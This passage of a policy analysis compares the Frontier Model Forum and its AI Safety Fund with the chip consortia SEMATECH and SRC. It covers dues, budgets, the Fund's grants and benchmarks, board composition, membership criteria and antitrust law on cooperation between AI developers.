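| Members' money per member, today's prices | about $18 million | $0.5 million | 36 |

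Consumer prices are an imperfect guide to what research costs. Intel told GAO that a plant for a new generation of memory chips cost $200 million in 1987–88, $360 million in 1990–91 and $720 million in 1993–94. SEMATECH's annual budget would have paid for one such plant in 1987–88 but little more than a quarter of one in 1993–94. The Forum mostly pays for people, and the Fund's grantees pay for people and computing, so neither faces costs that rise this way with each generation of chips.

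The table also doesn't show how much shared work a member got for its money. An average SEMATECH member paid about $7 million and had a claim on the results of a $200 million program, 28 times its own payment. The government paid half of the $200 million. A Forum member pays $500,000 towards a $3 million program, six times its own payment. SEMATECH was the better bargain only if each dollar of its program was as useful to a member as each dollar of the Forum's.

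The Forum's six members together have revenue of well over $1 trillion a year, so its dues amount to less than three dollars per million dollars of revenue. That ratio is misleading because SEMATECH based its dues on chip sales alone, while most of the Forum members' revenue comes from advertising, online retail, cloud computing and ordinary software. A fair comparison would use companies whose business is mainly frontier AI.

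### SEMATECH's dues applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are the simplest cases because they earn nearly all their revenue from their models. Under SEMATECH's rule, a member owed 1 percent of its sales up to a ceiling of $15 million, which it reached at $1.5 billion in sales. Each company sells far more than that in a year, so together they would owe $30 million, ten times what the Forum collects from all six members. If the ceiling had risen with consumer prices since 1990, their combined bill would be about $75 million.

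Without the ceiling, the two companies' dues would depend on their revenue. Press reports often give a run rate, which projects a recent month's or quarter's sales over a full year. For a fast-growing company, this is higher than its actual sales over the past twelve months. As an illustration, if each company had a run rate of $50 billion, dues of 1 percent would be $500 million each, or $1 billion together, more than 300 times the Forum's revenue. If each had actually sold $30 billion over the previous year, dues on those sales would total $600 million. At any realistic revenue, uncapped dues would far exceed the Forum's $3 million.

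The capped result is the fairer comparison. SEMATECH's rule did not require any company to pay anything close to $500 million, and a consortium should raise what its work costs rather than a fixed share of its members' income. But the percentage version of the ceiling would not work well with six members. If none could pay more than 15 percent of the private budget, together they could cover only 90 percent of it.

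Natcast, a more recent non-profit consortium created to run a national semiconductor research centre in the United States, planned to charge companies a much smaller share of their revenue than SEMATECH did. Its *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024) bases fees on semiconductor-related revenue and sets a top rate of $3 million a year for companies with more than $50 billion of it, with discounts in 2025 and 2026. The top fee is at most 0.006 percent of that revenue, compared with SEMATECH's 1 percent. It still equals the Forum's entire revenue, and if all six Forum members paid it, the Forum would have $18 million a year.

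The Forum could also apply Natcast's method to its larger members. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would count only revenue from frontier models, although they would have to agree on how much of their revenue from search advertising and office software subscriptions to attribute to those models.

### What the money had to buy

SEMATECH needed much of its budget for things that the Forum does not buy. GAO broke down the $990 million that SEMATECH spent or budgeted for 1988 to 1992:

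- $214 million for buildings and other capital, including $177 million for the chip plant, its utility building and the renovation of offices
- $135 million for factory supplies such as gases and chemicals
- $84 million for equipment bought for particular projects
- $287 million for outside research, mostly at equipment makers
- $270 million for staff, purchased services and other costs such as travel and the transfer of technology to members

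Only the last item resembles the Forum's spending. It comes to $54 million a year, or about $135 million in today's prices. Members paid roughly half of that, $68 million, or just under $5 million for each of the 14. On this basis, a SEMATECH member paid about ten times as much as a Forum member does. The true ratio is probably lower still, because some of those staff ran the plant or worked on its equipment, work that has no equivalent at the Forum.

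Counting the time that members' employees give to the Forum would narrow the gap further. SEMATECH's payroll included the engineers its members lent to it, but the Forum's accounts leave out this time. The Forum's tax filing lists each board member at one hour a week, and the staff who attend workshops and draft reports presumably give more. If ten specialists at each of the six companies spent a tenth of their time on Forum work, and each cost $500,000 a year to employ, their time would be worth $3 million a year, which would double the Forum's effective budget. The companies do not publish these hours, so this figure is only a rough illustration.

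SEMATECH's support for universities and national laboratories is its closest match to the Fund. SEMATECH spent $55.9 million on this over the same five years, which is about $11 million a year, or $28 million in today's prices. The Fund's $12 million, spread over its first three years, is $4 million a year, so SEMATECH spent about seven times as much on academic and laboratory research. It spent this much even though SRC, which many of the same companies supported, already existed to fund universities.

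These adjustments narrow the gap considerably but do not close it. The Forum's budget may still suit an organisation that convenes experts and publishes guidance, but it could not fund much original research or a laboratory that independently tested its members' models.

### Research money outside the Forum and the Fund

SEMATECH's dues were also a substantial part of what some members spent on research. NCR told GAO that it would spend 12 percent of its chip sales on research and development in 1992, including 1 percent on SEMATECH, or about a twelfth of the total. The corresponding figure for an AI developer would be the share of its safety research budget that goes to the Forum. For example, a $500,000 fee would be half of 1 percent of a $100 million annual budget. Developers do not generally publish such budgets, and they would have to agree on what counts as safety research to make the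 figures comparable.

Forum members also pay for outside safety research directly. In December 2023, two months after the Fund's launch, OpenAI, with support from Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. This program was nearly as large as the Fund, which four companies and several philanthropies had created together.

Governments have become important funders too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million) for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division. The starting sum alone was larger than the Fund. Like SEMATECH, the project combined public and corporate money, but it also had philanthropic money.

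The Forum's accounts therefore understate what its members spend on safety research outside their own laboratories. They also cannot show whether the Fund increased that spending. A company that gave $2 million to the Fund may have given $2 million less elsewhere, in which case the Fund changed who chose the projects but not how much research took place. To find out, an evaluator would need to know how much each company gave in outside grants before and after October 2023, and how much it had planned to give without the Fund.

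## What the Fund paid for and what came of it

The Fund has made 23 grants in two rounds, worth about $9.2 million altogether. Two grants from the first round supported tests of whether AI models can help with dangerous biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit SecureBio, is now among the tests of this kind that developers use most often. The other, a bacterial benchmark by the research company Nemesys Insights, has had much less visible use. The 11 grants in the second round are less than a year old, so most of their results are still to come.

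### From launch to award

When the Fund launched in October 2023, its founders promised a call for proposals within a few months. The Meridian Institute, which then ran the Fund, made the first grants without such a call and announced them in April 2024. The Frontier Model Forum says the money went to "solicited grantees", meaning researchers the Fund had approached.

The open calls came more than a year after the launch. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biosecurity, opened on 18 November 2024 and closed on 20 January 2025. It offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of a year or less, and the Fund planned to support a total of eight to ten projects across biosecurity and cybersecurity. In December the AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) invited work on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and on ways to authenticate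 AI-generated media. The grants website fundsforNGOs lists this call's limits as $500,000 and one year, and its deadline as 31 January.

Meridian ran out of money before any second-round awards were made. The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it would close, citing a shrinking pipeline of work and a poor funding climate for American non-profits. The Forum, which dates the announcement to June, took over the Fund and made the second-round awards in November. It published *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* on 11 December 2025.

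| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Invitation | Open calls |
| Date of award | Announced April 2024 | November 2025 |
| Grants | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | $5.2 million |
| Average grant | $333,000 | $473,000 |
| Proposals | – | More than 100 |

The second round accepted at most 11 percent of proposals. If the others asked for similar amounts, paying for all of them would have cost at least $47 million, about four times what the Fund ever had. Some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak, but the Fund clearly could not meet the demand for such grants.

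Biosecurity applicants waited about ten months from the deadline to the award, and the round took about a year from the opening of the first call. The Fund thus took as long to choose the projects as it gave teams to carry them out. Meridian's closure explains part of the delay, though nearly four months had already passed when it announced the closure. Because AI models change quickly, a team that designed a study around the best models of January 2025 would probably have had to revise it by November.

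### How much is left

The two rounds add up to $9.2 million, but the Frontier Model Forum says more than $10 million was allocated. Rounding is unlikely to explain the difference, since the total would reach $10 million only if the first round cost at least $4.8 million.

The larger figure may include the cost of running the Fund. If running costs took 10 percent of the $12 million, or $1.2 million, the total allocated would be $10.4 million, leaving $1.6 million. That would be enough for three more grants of the second round's average size, or five if there were no running costs.

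The Forum may also have counted grants outside the two rounds. *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) describes a large laboratory study that the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. The study compares novices helped by an AI model with novices who have only the internet. However, the Forum's annual report attributes the $10 million to its partnership with the Fund and mentions direct grants separately, so administration is the more likely explanation.

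### Which safety questions got money

The annual report describes the first round's subjects in one sentence, listing biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI. It names only two of the 12 recipients, SecureBio and Nemesys. The Forum's announcement of the second round lists every recipient with a project title, so those projects can be roughly grouped.

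| Subject | Grantee | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming |
| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design |
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | Human performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI |
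| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and human study, probably on industrial control systems |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Risk tests for agents that operate computers |
| Oversight of agents | Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own |
| Oversight of agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents |
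| Oversight of agents | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions among groups of agents |
| Resistance to attack | FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models |

Seven of the 11 projects concern biology or cybersecurity, which also dominate the Forum's own work. At least seven mainly measure what models can do or how they fail. Apollo, Caltech and the Institute for Decentralized AI are building something that could detect or limit harm. The emphasis on measurement follows from the Fund's founding purpose, but it leaves gaps even within the subjects the Fund advertised. In its biosecurity call, the Fund asked for methods of removing hazardous knowledge from a model, and for safeguards that survive when someone modifies an open-weight model (one that anybody can download). No project title mentions either. No title mentions AI-generated media, though the annual report lists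 synthetic content among the risks the second round addresses.

Other subjects barely appear in the second round. No title refers to interpretability (the study of how models work internally) or to training methods for making models pursue the aims their developers intend. Nor does any title refer to chemical or nuclear risks, or to protecting models from theft.

A small fund has to leave out a great deal, and other funders have covered some of these subjects. The British AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the total funding of its Alignment Project as £27 million (about $36 million), nearly four times the value of all the Fund's grants. Several of the Forum's members also back the British project, so the Fund's low spending on alignment may reflect a sensible division of labour. That explanation is less convincing for the gaps in open-weight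 safeguards and the removal of hazardous knowledge, because the Fund had asked for proposals on both.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's test contains 322 questions about practical troubleshooting in laboratory work with viruses, a skill scientists often learn from experience and colleagues. Many of the questions include original photographs or microscope images. SecureBio designed the questions so that an internet search would not turn up the answers.

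Dozens of expert virologists supplied the questions, each of which requires a model to select every correct answer from a list. This makes guessing correctly much harder than in an ordinary multiple-choice test. If a question has five statements and only the exact selection earns credit, there are 32 possible selections, and a random guess succeeds about 3 percent of the time.

SecureBio also gave virologists questions from their own specialities, and they averaged 22.1 percent with internet access, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The test is evidently hard, although experts can also score badly because a question is ambiguous or they disagree about the right answer. A model that scores well above 22 percent gives better written troubleshooting advice on these questions than the average specialist. A novice might still be unable to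 use the advice successfully, since laboratory work also takes manual skill and patience. The Forum's laboratory study with Sentinel Bio addresses much more directly whether a novice could.

Developers have widely adopted the test. Epoch AI found that it is one of the three publicly described benchmarks AI companies use most often to assess biological risk. OpenAI used it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which examined how dangerous malicious users could make a freely downloadable model. A developer outside the Forum, apparently xAI, named the test in its safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes.

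Developers' published scores are not always comparable, so a reader comparing two models has to check which questions each developer used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports results only for questions that need no image, and cautions against treating them as a score on the complete benchmark. It says the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, so Beam answered at most 107. The Forum's total is 322. The reason for the difference is unclear, though SecureBio may have removed questions since 2025.

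SecureBio does not publish the questions but makes them available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Restricting access limits the risk of misuse and makes the answers less likely to end up in a model's training data, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are sound.

Developers' use of the test is the best evidence that the Fund has produced something valuable, but it is weaker evidence that the result depended on the Fund's money. The Forum says it "supported" the test's development but gives neither the size of the grant nor the share of the costs it covered. If SecureBio received the first round's average of $333,000, the Fund paid about $1,000 per question, which seems cheap for a test that several developers use. But another donor might have paid instead. SecureBio has produced other tests that developers use and that the Forum does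 not list among the Fund's results, so it could evidently find money elsewhere. The grant may still have made the test larger or brought it out sooner, which would matter in a field that moves this fast.

### The bacterial benchmark

Nemesys Insights tried to correct what its researchers saw as a weakness in existing tests. Most tests ask many unrelated questions and report the share that a model answers correctly. But a model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly may be a greater risk than one that answers 50, if its 40 include everything needed to complete one harmful task and the other model's 50 are scattered over many subjects.

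Nemesys therefore organised its questions by what an attacker would have to accomplish. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a structure with nine categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Ten biosecurity experts helped define the structure and tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology then wrote questions for each task, because a novice and a specialist would ask a model for different kinds of help. They produced 2,991 questions. The researchers removed duplicates, unclear questions and those that anyone could easily answer without AI, which left 1,361.

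Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) used these questions to guide the next stage, described in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*. They collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from existing benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and people writing prompts online. They discarded duplicates, low-quality prompts and prompts that could not show uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get from ordinary sources such as a search engine. The final benchmark has 1,010 prompts.

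The prompts call for long written answers that a computer cannot readily mark. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on one openly available model, which the researchers did not name for security reasons. Fifteen experts graded 942 replies, rating each on five scales, including accuracy, completeness and danger to the public. The researchers concluded that the benchmark was a viable and rapid way to assess risk.

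It is debatable whether the bacterial benchmark is "rapid". Each expert received 200 to 400 replies, for a total of 3,000 to 6,000 sets of ratings for a single model. At five minutes each, these would take specialists 250 to 500 hours. A developer can run a multiple-choice test on every new version of a model for little more than the cost of computing. The bacterial benchmark probably measures risk more fully, but it suits an occasional detailed review better than routine testing.

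The benchmark has been only partly released. In June 2025 the Forum expected to release the dataset, the tools for using it and the research papers after a review of whether they could help an attacker. That December Nemesys published the three papers, which describe the dataset but do not reproduce it. It withheld the detailed list of tasks and part of the structure, and offered the full structure on request to people with an established record in AI safety. This caution is reasonable, but it means that few outsiders can judge the benchmark's quality.

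There is little sign that developers use the framework. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of AI systems that do biological research, describes it as a notable effort but uses an older multiple-choice test, WMDP, for comparison because that test is more standard. The closest link to a Forum member is with Amazon. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nemesys tested the company's model with 120 prompts and that three experts scored each reply. Half the prompts were in synthetic biology, so this set was probably separate from the framework. The Fund's grant may still have helped Nemesys develop the expertise that Amazon drew on.

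### Early results from the second round

Second-round projects could last up to a year. If they began soon after the awards in November 2025, many are still running in October 2026. Papers also often appear months after the work ends, so a lack of published results from a grantee would mean little at this stage.

SecureBio's work shows how difficult it can be to credit a result to a grant. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) presents three tests of whether AI agents can use software and laboratory automation for biological work. Biologists spent 175 hours on the same tasks, and every model tested outperformed the median expert on all three. SecureBio's second grant from the Fund covers a very similar subject, but the Fund awarded it in November 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI had cited the tests in documents about their models earlier that year. The grant therefore cannot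 explain why developers took up the tests, though it may be paying for further work of the same kind.

### One-year grants and SRC's contracts

SRC's university projects often have to last long enough for a doctoral student to finish. The Fund's open calls limited projects to one year. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year for five years, the average second-round grant of $473,000 would nearly cover the $500,000 total, but the time limit rules out spreading it over five years. A university could instead employ a postdoctoral researcher or a student who was already enrolled, and would have to find another funder after the year ended.

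Universities received four of the Fund's 11 second-round grants, and the rest went to research institutes, non-profits and companies. These other organisations can put together a team quickly and have less need to fit the work around a degree. However, they train fewer new researchers, and the supply of graduates was one of the main reasons chip companies paid for SRC.

The one-year limit suits projects that test AI models, since a benchmark that took five years to build might be obsolete by the time it was finished. SecureBio and Nemesys both finished within about 14 months of the first round's announcement. But the limit is poorly suited to questions that need sustained effort, such as how to make safeguards hold up when someone modifies a model.

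The gap between rounds is harder to defend. SecureBio and Nemesys received grants in both rounds, so good work could lead to further support, as it can at SRC. But they had finished their first projects by June 2025 and received nothing more from the Fund until November. Organisations that depend on such grants would need other income to keep their staff between them. SRC issues regular calls, so a research team can plan its next proposal, whereas the Fund has never published a schedule.

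The Fund could not copy SRC's use of company mentors unchanged. A chip company's mentor works on a problem that the company shares with the university team, but a mentor from an AI company might be helping a team find faults in that company's own model. The team would benefit from the mentor's technical knowledge, but outsiders would have reason to question how independent the team's work was.

### From an outside administrator to the Forum

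Under Meridian, the Fund was separate from the AI companies, but not entirely. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) described a partnership with the Forum that would draw on the companies' expertise. The Forum planned an advisory committee for Meridian that would include experts from AI companies, independent experts and people with grantmaking experience. But Meridian, which managed the grants, had no AI models of its own. Applicants to the biosecurity call were told that the Fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out an award.

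Since Meridian's closure the Forum has managed the Fund itself, so the earlier description on its web page of the Fund as ["administered independently"](#) by Meridian no longer applies. The Forum's board consists of employees of its six members, and the change moved control towards those companies. They include Amazon and Meta, which the Forum does not list among the Fund's donors. The philanthropic donors have no seats on the board.

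 The Frontier Model Forum also invited researchers at that time to register their interest in future rounds, an invitation that it has since dropped.

There was a good practical case for the transfer. Meridian was laying off most of its staff while more than 100 applicants waited for a decision, and the Forum already knew the Fund and its donors. Running the Fund directly may also save the cost of a second organisation. Most importantly, the Forum is in regular contact with the safety teams that would use the results, so it can tell grantees which tests the companies lack and pass finished tests on to those teams.

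The case against this arrangement is that the Forum, the companies' own association, now decides who gets money to look for dangers in their products. This matters even if the Forum never openly rejects critics. Applicants may choose less contentious topics because they expect the Forum to prefer those, and a grantee who hopes for another award may soften an unwelcome finding. SRC's sponsors have always influenced what it funds, as is normal in a research consortium, but chip companies that steer research towards their own needs mostly risk wasting their own money. If an AI company steers safety research away from an awkward question, other people remain exposed to the danger.

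The second round shows no obvious sign of such bias. FAR.AI's work on attacks and the University of Illinois's tests of computer-using agents could embarrass the Forum's members. But the evidence is limited, because the Forum has not published the rejected proposals or named the reviewers, and it described the selection only as a "rigorous review process". The calls closed under Meridian and the awards came under the Forum, so it is also unclear which of them did more of the selecting. The 11 grants are therefore weak evidence of how the Forum would run a round from start to finish.

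It may never do so. At the end of August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed only two rounds of grants, and its latest news about the Fund was its December 2025 announcement. The Forum could instead spend the remaining money by approaching researchers directly, as Meridian did in the first round.

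## Who governs and who belongs

The Forum's board now also oversees the Fund. The Forum's annual report of December 2025 lists the board's six members, one from each company.

| Company | Board member | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
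| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

None of the six is a researcher or an engineer, and five work in policy or public affairs. Foster is among the five despite her technical-sounding title, because she has spoken for Amazon's cloud business on public policy, including before a Canadian parliamentary committee. The sixth, Crampton, is a lawyer who oversees Microsoft's internal rules for responsible AI, which probably gives her more influence over products than a policy adviser has.

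Investments also tie five of the six companies with seats into two groups. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to AI Central's July 2026 newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic. Only Meta is outside both groups. The companies still compete hard, so their representatives may well disagree, but these ties strengthen the case for giving a seat to someone who works for none of them.

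### The missing advisory board

The founders seem to have understood that case from the start. In July 2023 they promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide the Forum's strategy. They repeated the promise on 25 October, when they named Chris Meserole executive director (Reuters, 2023). In September 2024 the Forum still said on its website that a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society, would inform its work, but it had removed that sentence by September 2026.

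The Forum appears never to have appointed anyone. It has announced no names, and its annual report lists no advisers. It also does not seem to have explained why it dropped the plan.

The Forum does consult outsiders on technical subjects. Its biology group, for example, meets every two months and includes experts from outside the member companies. They discuss threats and tests but have no standing role in deciding what the Forum works on or how it spends its money. An advisory board could not have overruled the six companies either. It would have been useful mainly because independent people would have seen the Forum's plans early and could have objected, or resigned publicly if ignored.

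### Who ran and watched the chip consortia

Industry control is normal for a research consortium. SEMATECH's board also consisted mainly of members' representatives, as SRC's does. The three organizations differ in whom the companies chose to represent them and who monitored the companies.

SEMATECH's members sent executives who ran technology and manufacturing, and a separate technical advisory board examined the research program. Its first two chief executives were technologists. Robert Noyce, who had co-founded Intel, co-invented the integrated circuit and helped create SRC, ran SEMATECH from 1988 until his death in 1990. His successor, William Spencer, was a physicist who had been the senior technical officer at Xerox. Meserole came to the Forum from a think tank. That background suits an organisation that has to get companies and governments to agree, but is less useful for judging whether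 a disputed test works.

SEMATECH also answered to the government. The defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 1987 attached conditions to the federal money. SEMATECH had to consult the Defense Department on its operating plan, submit to an independent audit each year and open its records to GAO. The act also created a 12-member council to advise on SEMATECH's goals and review its progress. Five members were federal officials and the president appointed the other seven, one of whom had to represent small business.

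This oversight put mistakes such as the investment in GCA on record, though it did not prevent them. Much of what outsiders know about SEMATECH's unused factory space, disappointed members and change of direction comes from GAO's reviews. The Forum takes no comparable federal subsidy, so no congressional auditor interviews its members or asks what they got for their fees. SEMATECH's members accepted such scrutiny as a condition of receiving about $100 million a year in federal money.

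Company executives on SRC's board set its direction and budget, while engineers from member companies sit on technical advisory boards that define research needs and help judge proposals. Larry Sumney, who led SRC for more than three decades, came from the Defense Department, where he had directed a program on very fast integrated circuits. The Fund's unnamed reviewers must make the same kind of technical judgement as SRC's engineers when they choose grants.

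### What a board member can promise

Policy staff and technical staff can commit a company to different things. Suppose the Forum recommends that every member run a new two-week virology test before releasing a model. A head of policy can publicly endorse the recommendation and defend it to a regulator, but somebody else has to assign the evaluators, reserve the computers and accept a possible delay. A head of research could say whether the test was practical and perhaps start using it the next day, but would usually need to involve lawyers and policy staff before promising a government that the company would always use it. Neither could normally hold back a profitable model without the chief executive's agreement.

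Policy staff are a sensible choice for some of the Forum's work. The information-sharing agreement that members signed in March 2025 raised questions of confidentiality and competition law that few engineers could have settled. Technical staff also take part in the Forum's working groups, below the board. But board members may agree on a practice that their companies' engineers consider unworkable, or a good idea from a working group may never reach anyone who controls a release date. SEMATECH's executives could more easily connect board decisions with technical work, because they oversaw factories and could change what those factories bought.

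Events in September 2026 suggest that AI developers make their largest safety decisions without going through the Forum's board. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to slow improvements to their models. According to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call. OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses. Each would give the other access to its models and promise not to keep the other's data. Such testing would fit the Forum's mandate well, but the two companies were arranging it directly.

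Another arrangement came from the White House on 29 September, when six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This comes close to the Forum's first mandate, but the membership differs. Four of the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Forum, but xAI and the chip maker Nvidia do not. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

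Chief executives made these commitments or signed them personally, which suggests they do not expect their representatives at the Forum to make such commitments for them. The Forum's absence from these talks is not a failure in itself, because the companies did not create it to decide how fast they train models.

### The Forum's entry requirements

A company needs more than a powerful model to join. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in June 2025, sets out three criteria:

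- **Capability.** The company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **A record of safety.** It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and that it supports outside evaluations and independent research.
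- **A commitment to contribute.** It must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and help to pay for its safety work for at least three years.

The second criterion has no real counterpart at SEMATECH, which wanted American chip makers that would pay their dues and did not ask them to prove that their factories were well run. The criterion gives membership some meaning, because a company cannot join simply to improve its reputation. But it also keeps out the developers with the weakest safety practices, who might have most to learn from the others. The Forum can partly make up for this by publishing its advice, though engineers at excluded companies still miss the chance to question the people who wrote it. The criteria also leave much to judgement. For example, a company's review process might have the power on paper to suspend a deployment but never have used it.

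If the founders also made a three-year commitment in July 2023, theirs expired in July 2026. Amazon's and Meta's will expire in May 2027. Renewal would be weaker evidence that members value the Forum than continued payments were for SEMATECH, because the Forum's fee appears small enough for a large company to renew without much thought.

### Who belongs and who does not

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were all on the Frontier Model Forum's membership page in June 2025, and each had a board member that December. A copy of the Forum's home page from August 2026 names only the four founders, leaving out Amazon and Meta. The copy may have missed their logos, and there is no known announcement that either company has left, so both are very probably still members. A sponsor who needs certainty can ask the Forum for a current list.

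The most prominent American developer outside the Forum is Elon Musk's xAI. It trains large general-purpose models and has published a safety framework, so it seems to meet at least part of the admission test. It is unclear whether xAI ever applied or whether the Forum would accept its safety record. Nvidia, which develops models as well as chips, is not a member either. Outside the United States, non-members include Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China.

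None of these companies appears to have given a public reason for staying out. Some may not meet the Forum's definition of a frontier developer, and others may see little benefit in paying for advice they can read for free. Politics is an obvious obstacle for the Chinese companies. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) cited a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese rivals from copying their models. The three companies are unlikely to want to discuss their weaknesses with those rivals.

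SEMATECH covered more of its field. Its 14 founding members accounted for about 80 percent of American chip manufacturing, although it excluded foreign companies at first. Nobody has calculated a similar share for the Forum, and the result would depend on whether it counted computing power, users or revenue. An 80 percent share would also mean less in AI safety, because a single developer outside the Forum could release a model that causes a disaster, whereas a chip consortium with most of the industry can improve most of its factories.

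### Why companies left SEMATECH

Smaller chip makers were discontented despite SEMATECH's wide coverage. T. J. Rodgers, chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor, became the best-known critic. He argued that SEMATECH used public money to help large, established companies, and he objected to arrangements that gave its members first access to new equipment. The minimum fee and the loan of engineers to Austin also burdened small companies most.

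Some members were dissatisfied too. LSI Logic and Micron Technology left in 1992, and Harris had left by early 1993. All three had joined before SEMATECH turned to equipment makers, a change that especially disappointed LSI Logic and Harris. After the change, their dues helped pay for better machines that competitors outside SEMATECH could eventually buy.

SEMATECH survived the loss of three of its 14 members, which were generally smaller than those that stayed. But outsiders learned from the departures that the move towards suppliers, despite its benefits, had drawbacks that satisfied members had little reason to mention. No company is known to have left the Forum. All six members may be satisfied, or they may stay only because the fee is low and publicly leaving a safety organisation would look bad.

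SRC found it easier to widen its membership. It began as an American organisation and opened its main research program to foreign companies around 2000. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, TSMC of Taiwan and Arm of Britain have since helped sponsor its joint program with the Defense Department. University research suits such expansion because a new member brings money and can hire from the same pool of students without seeing the other members' factories. If the Forum admitted a foreign developer, the other members would have to decide whether to show it the flaws in their models.

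### What the 1984 act offers

Competitors that work together also have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Before 1984, companies that planned joint research could not be sure which approach a court would take, and a rival that sued successfully could collect three times its losses.

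The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced both risks. It guaranteed that courts would apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. It also limited damages to actual losses if a venture registered by disclosing its members and plans to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), normally within 90 days of signing its agreement. Registration does not make an illegal agreement legal, but it reduces what rivals can collect. If they prove that a venture cost them $100 million, they can collect $100 million from a registered venture, instead of $300 million from an unregistered one.

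SRC and SEMATECH both registered. The Forum probably has not, since neither its annual report nor its governance page mentions registration. The agencies publish registration notices in the Federal Register, so a search there would settle the question.

Registration might help the Forum if it paid for joint research or built shared tests. Congress later extended the act to joint production and to organisations that develop standards, though it did not protect the companies taking part in standards work. But the act does not cover agreements that restrict members' separate research, unless the restriction is needed to protect trade secrets. It would therefore offer little protection to developers that agreed to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis from October 2026, also concludes that the act protects such agreements only partly.

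### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei raised this problem in his September essay. He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, they might set capability checkpoints, where a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further. He also suggested limits on the computing power used in training and on the use of AI to improve AI. He wrote that some of this would need government support, including "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

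Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded within days. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. He objected to the combination of two requests because new regulations would make it harder for challengers to enter the market, and an exemption would then let established companies cooperate behind that barrier. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, made a related complaint about leaving the rules to a small group of companies with common commercial interests.

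OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the three could discuss it without a waiver. This conflicts less with Amodei's position than it seems to, because Lehane was speaking only about safety discussions. Amodei's plan included limits on what companies could develop, and those limits carry most of the legal risk.

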